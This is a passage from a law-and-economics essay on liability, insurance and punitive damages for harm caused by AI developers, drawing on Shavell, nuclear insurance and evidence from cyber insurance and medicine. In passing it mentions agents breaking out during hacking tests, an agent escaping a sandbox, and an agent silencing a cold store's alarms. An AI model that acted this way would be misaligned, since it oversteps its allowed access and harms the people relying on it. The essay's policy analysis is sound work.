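The idea works best when one party's precaution is enough to prevent the harm. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) also covers cases where both sides can reduce the risk. Ashby, for instance, could have put a battery-powered thermometer in the cold store.

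### Care and activity

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and the harm if one happens is h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and any harm, so it chooses the best level of precaution, which is the one that minimizes their combined cost. Under negligence, it chooses the same level if courts set the standard of care there, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

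Negligence and strict liability have different effects on care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how hard its engineers looked for odd behaviour during training. Negligence gives the developer little reason to spend money on that search, because no court will notice if it doesn't. Under strict liability, the developer gains from any precaution that works.

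Negligence and strict liability also have different effects on how much of a risky activity a company carries on, a point Shavell first developed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose Millgate's agent saves $50,000 a year on electricity, and Millgate buys the $40,000 safeguard that a careful landlord would buy. The remaining 1% chance of losing Ashby's medicines is an expected loss of $20,000 a year. When both companies' costs are counted, the agent loses $10,000 a year, so Millgate should switch it off. Under negligence Millgate will keep it, because a careful landlord owes Ashby nothing and Millgate comes out $10,000 ahead. Under strict liability Millgate would have to count the $20,000 as well.

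For a frontier developer, the activity might be running agents through hacking exercises. A court in a negligence case could examine how carefully the developer ran each exercise without considering whether it should have run fewer.

Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to harm. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability where limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems true of the Hugging Face break-in, since the company could hardly have avoided it by doing less business.

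### When the loss is larger than the company

All of this assumes the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Suppose an AI developer has a 0.2% chance this year of causing a $100 billion loss, and a $60 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so the developer ought to buy it. But if the developer has only $20 billion, under strict liability the precaution would save it 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million, so it will decline.

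A negligence rule gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution, because a developer that takes due care is not liable. Doing so cuts its expected liability from 0.2% of its assets to zero. It will therefore buy the precaution if its assets are at least $30 billion, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. With $20 billion, it declines under either rule.

In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that precautions are effectively cheaper for a judgment-proof company, because it might have lost the money it spends on them to victims anyway. But for such an unlikely disaster the discount is trivial, about $60,000 on the $60 million.

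Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay a $20 billion judgment. Many of the start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. This assessment dates from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and Trout warns that the start-ups' fortunes can change quickly.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason AI developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. Safety research also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, a problem that liability alone does little to solve, as a post from the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. Trout's conclusion may well be right for the richest developers and a $20 billion loss. It is less convincing for a $100 billion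 loss, or for a company like Corvane, which could owe $400 million after a single faulty update.

### Insurance can help or hurt

A company whose insurer will pay for a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell showed that its severity depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can easily check a precaution can charge less to companies that take it, which restores the incentive. A nuclear plant's insurer might easily verify that a safety device is there but struggle to tell how well the utility trains its operators. An AI insurer could check that test machines are offline more easily than it could judge how thoroughly researchers had looked for a mislearned target.

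Suppose the law requires the developer with $20 billion to insure the other $80 billion of its possible loss. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, a fair premium would be $160 million a year, or $80 million with the precaution. The precaution would save the developer $80 million on its premium and cut its own expected losses by $20 million, so the developer would buy it for $60 million. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save only the $20 million and would again decline the precaution.

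The law would have to make this insurance compulsory, because few companies would choose to pay $160 million a year to cover losses that victims would otherwise bear if the company went bankrupt.

If a court decides the loss was not an accident, the insurance does not cover it. The table compares the results under strict liability for this developer and for a richer one with $200 billion. In each case, the policy would cover losses above $20 billion.

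| | What the precaution saves the $20 billion developer | What it saves the $200 billion developer | What the smaller developer's victims can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an accident, so no cover | $20 million: declines | $100 million: buys | $20 billion |
| Accident, and the premium reflects the precaution | $100 million: buys | $100 million: buys | $100 billion |
| Accident, and the premium ignores the precaution | $20 million: declines | $20 million: declines | $100 billion |

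Denying cover makes sense for the richer developer if insurers can't price the precaution, because the developer then has the whole loss at stake and its victims can still collect. For the smaller developer, denying cover costs the victims $80 billion and gives the company no more reason to be careful than cover at a flat premium would. Denying cover would make the company more careful only if the policy would also have covered the first $20 billion, leaving the developer with nothing of its own at stake.

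The Meta ruling may be good for safety in Meta's case, because Meta can pay large judgments without its insurers. But if a court applied the same reasoning to Corvane, Ashby could be left with an unpaid judgment against a bankrupt company.

A developer also has to choose its precautions long before any court classifies the harm. If the richer developer pays a flat premium and thinks there is an even chance that a court will deny cover, the precaution is worth $60 million to it on average, exactly what it costs. Uncertainty about what counts as an "accident" can therefore preserve some deterrence, but it also leads to years of litigation.

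### Punitive damages for near misses

Once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets bigger, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier AI, would therefore use punitive damages to make developers take account of losses they could never pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A court would impose them after a smaller incident that could have been a catastrophe.

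In the example, the smaller developer could not pay $80 billion of the possible loss, and that unpaid part has an expected value of $160 million a year. Suppose the same weakness has a 4% chance each year of causing a minor incident, and the precaution would halve that chance too. If courts awarded $4 billion in punitive damages for each minor incident, the developer would expect to pay $160 million a year without the precaution and $80 million with it. It would then buy the precaution, as it would with well-priced insurance.

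But $4 billion is the right figure only if there are 20 minor incidents for every catastrophe. If there are 200, the right figure is $400 million, and no court has the data to tell which ratio is correct. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that these risks are very hard to estimate, but replies that other ways of governing AI face the same problem. That is true, although a regulator can revise an estimate more easily than a court can revise a judgment.

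Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The commentary argues that this requirement fits poorly with deterrence and that state courts could drop it themselves. If they did, a developer could owe punitive damages for harm that everyone agreed was an accident.

The Constitution limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, and $4 billion is 2,000 times Ashby's loss. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm.

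### The nuclear model

American nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance can work for a rare disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors and a possible 5% surcharge, the total available, including the private insurance, is about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

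The scheme gets money to victims quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

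It also reduces disputes over whether a disaster was an accident. Operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release, and claims can include incidents caused by theft or sabotage. A similar rule for AI would let victims recover damages without debating whether an agent's purposeful behaviour counted as accidental.

The nuclear liability system gives operators much weaker financial incentives for safety. An operator's share of the common fund is at most about $166 million, so a precaution that made a $100 billion disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely would save that operator only about $166,000 in expected payments to the fund. Operators have other reasons to be careful, including federal inspectors and the value of their reactors, but critics who call the liability limit a subsidy have a point. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the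 public, while liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Insurers have done fairly well at assessing the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, inspects plants and adds surcharges for the riskier ones. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from the pool's premiums that the insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents supported the insurers' estimate.

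Trout would adapt this model for a few frontier developers. Each would have to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, from an insurer it didn't own. Governments would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, by threatening to make the insurance industry set up a pool if they refused. A mutual could also fund safety research, since all its members would benefit.

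Developers would find it difficult to pay for $2 billion of cover. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured, which would be $120 million to $200 million a year. He expects the market to fail if the requirement goes much above $500 million. A handful of developers also could not share losses as 95 nuclear reactors do, because five of them paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion.

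Compulsory insurance can also reduce competition. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that it can keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when their work would be worthwhile. And insurance can't make developers pay for harm if no one is liable for it, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group.

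### Would insurers make AI safer?

The case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers charging careful developers less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this, because cyber insurers have largely failed to. Most companies never had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and after a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

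Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its encryption or login checks. Many feared that closer inspection would drive customers to a competitor. Insurers ended up basing most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, which resembles the flat premium in the table. Schwarcz and Wolff expect telling customers apart to be even harder with AI, because experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

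Trout answers that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers' losses were 32.4% of their premiums. But an insurer can predict its total claims accurately without giving individual customers a reason to be careful.

His better answer is that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack a basic safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) an industry standard. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover hacking tests on machines connected to the internet. That refusal would have addressed the failure that Anthropic blames for its break-ins, though it would do less about an agent that finds its own way out of a sandbox.

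Developers have a reason to run fewer agents if their insurer charges for each one, even if the insurer knows nothing about how carefully they run them.

### Evidence from other fields

An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of costly judgments can push AI companies towards safer practices. Studies of other industries suggest that it can, but that the effect depends largely on how insurers set their prices.

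The closest match to the table comes from underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of leaks at individual sites. Michigan had paid for clean-ups from a state fund that did not charge owners more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20% after the state closed the fund and owners had to turn to private insurers, which did charge more for riskier tanks. Owners had an incentive to replace old tanks, and insurers could easily check a tank's age, whereas it is much harder to check what an AI agent has learned.

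Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) tested the judgment-proof problem using records from Texas, which had tightened its insurance requirement for oil and gas producers. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better records. These results support both compulsory insurance and Shavell's warning about companies with few assets.

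Monitoring can change behaviour too. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became about 30% safer.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty soldiers, who couldn't sue over careless treatment at American military hospitals, with their families, who could. Using this comparison and hospital closures that forced patients to go elsewhere, they estimated that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do under the threat of lawsuits may therefore protect the doctor more than the patient.

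But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that liability does protect patients. They compared five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006 with states that did not, and found that preventable hospital injuries gradually rose after the caps. Both results can be true if liability prevents some injuries and also leads doctors to order some useless tests. Developers might likewise fix some real dangers and also produce documents mainly to look good in court.

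### Does it pay not to know?

Test results can count against a developer in court and, in California, in a dispute with its insurer. A developer might therefore decide not to run tests.

Suppose again that Corvane's 200 buildings each have a 4% chance a year of losing $2 million of stock, for an expected loss of $16 million a year, and that Corvane has full cover at a flat premium. A test would reveal the problem, and a repair would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $4 million. If Corvane never runs the test, its insurer may have to pay for all the losses. If it runs the test, makes the repair and keeps selling the agent, a California court might hold that the remaining losses came from a known risk and were not accidents. Corvane would then bear the $4 million itself, leaving it worse off than if it had never run the test, even though the test and repair prevented $12 million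 of expected losses a year.

New York's rule reduces this problem, because a company that takes a calculated risk there can still be covered. An insurer could also reverse the incentive by charging $16 million to cover an untested agent.

A company can be liable in negligence for a risk it did not know about, but a claimant will find it harder to prove what a test would have shown than to quote the results of one the company ran.

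Cybersecurity provides good evidence of this kind of avoidance. Schwarcz and Wolff, with Daniel Woods, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). They found that lawyers often told the experts investigating a breach not to recommend improvements, and frequently refused to let them write a report, in case a claimant obtained it. Insurers often supply these lawyers. Schwarcz and Wolff report that because of these restrictions, even insurers can't always tell from their own claims which safeguards a company had in place when it was breached.

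OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins, and LASST has used OpenAI's account against the company in court. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is wiser.

Disclosing errors does not always lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the full programme began. Monthly lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study covered a single hospital system and had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. A hospital can apologise to one patient at a time, whereas a developer's disclosure may reach thousands of possible claimants at once.

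Strict liability would remove part of the problem. Corvane would owe Ashby compensation whether or not it had run the test, so it would gain from finding the fault early. Trout adds that clear, strict rules leave insurers less to gain from helping customers hide information. But strict liability would not change an insurance policy that excludes risks the company knew about.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report risks and incidents, and they praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) for doing so. Reports would give insurers and regulators the kind of data they lacked in cybersecurity. But a duty to report known risks can give companies another reason not to look for them. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell showed this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), using a model in which companies investigate more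 when they can keep bad findings to themselves. A reporting law therefore works better if it also specifies which tests developers must run.

Another remedy is to limit how claimants can use the reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send analyses of their errors to a safety organisation, and patients generally can't use those analyses in a malpractice suit. They can still use the original medical records. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer's analysis of a failure but let claimants use the agent's logs. Ashby would lose the engineers' explanation of what went wrong, which could be its best evidence, but it could still use the logs to show that the agent had silenced the alarms.

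Insurers could solve part of the problem by stating in the policy that test results the developer has disclosed do not, by themselves, make a later loss expected or non-accidental. The insurer could require the repair and charge for the remaining risk. Corvane could then run the test without losing its cover for the 1% chance of harm that remains after the repair.
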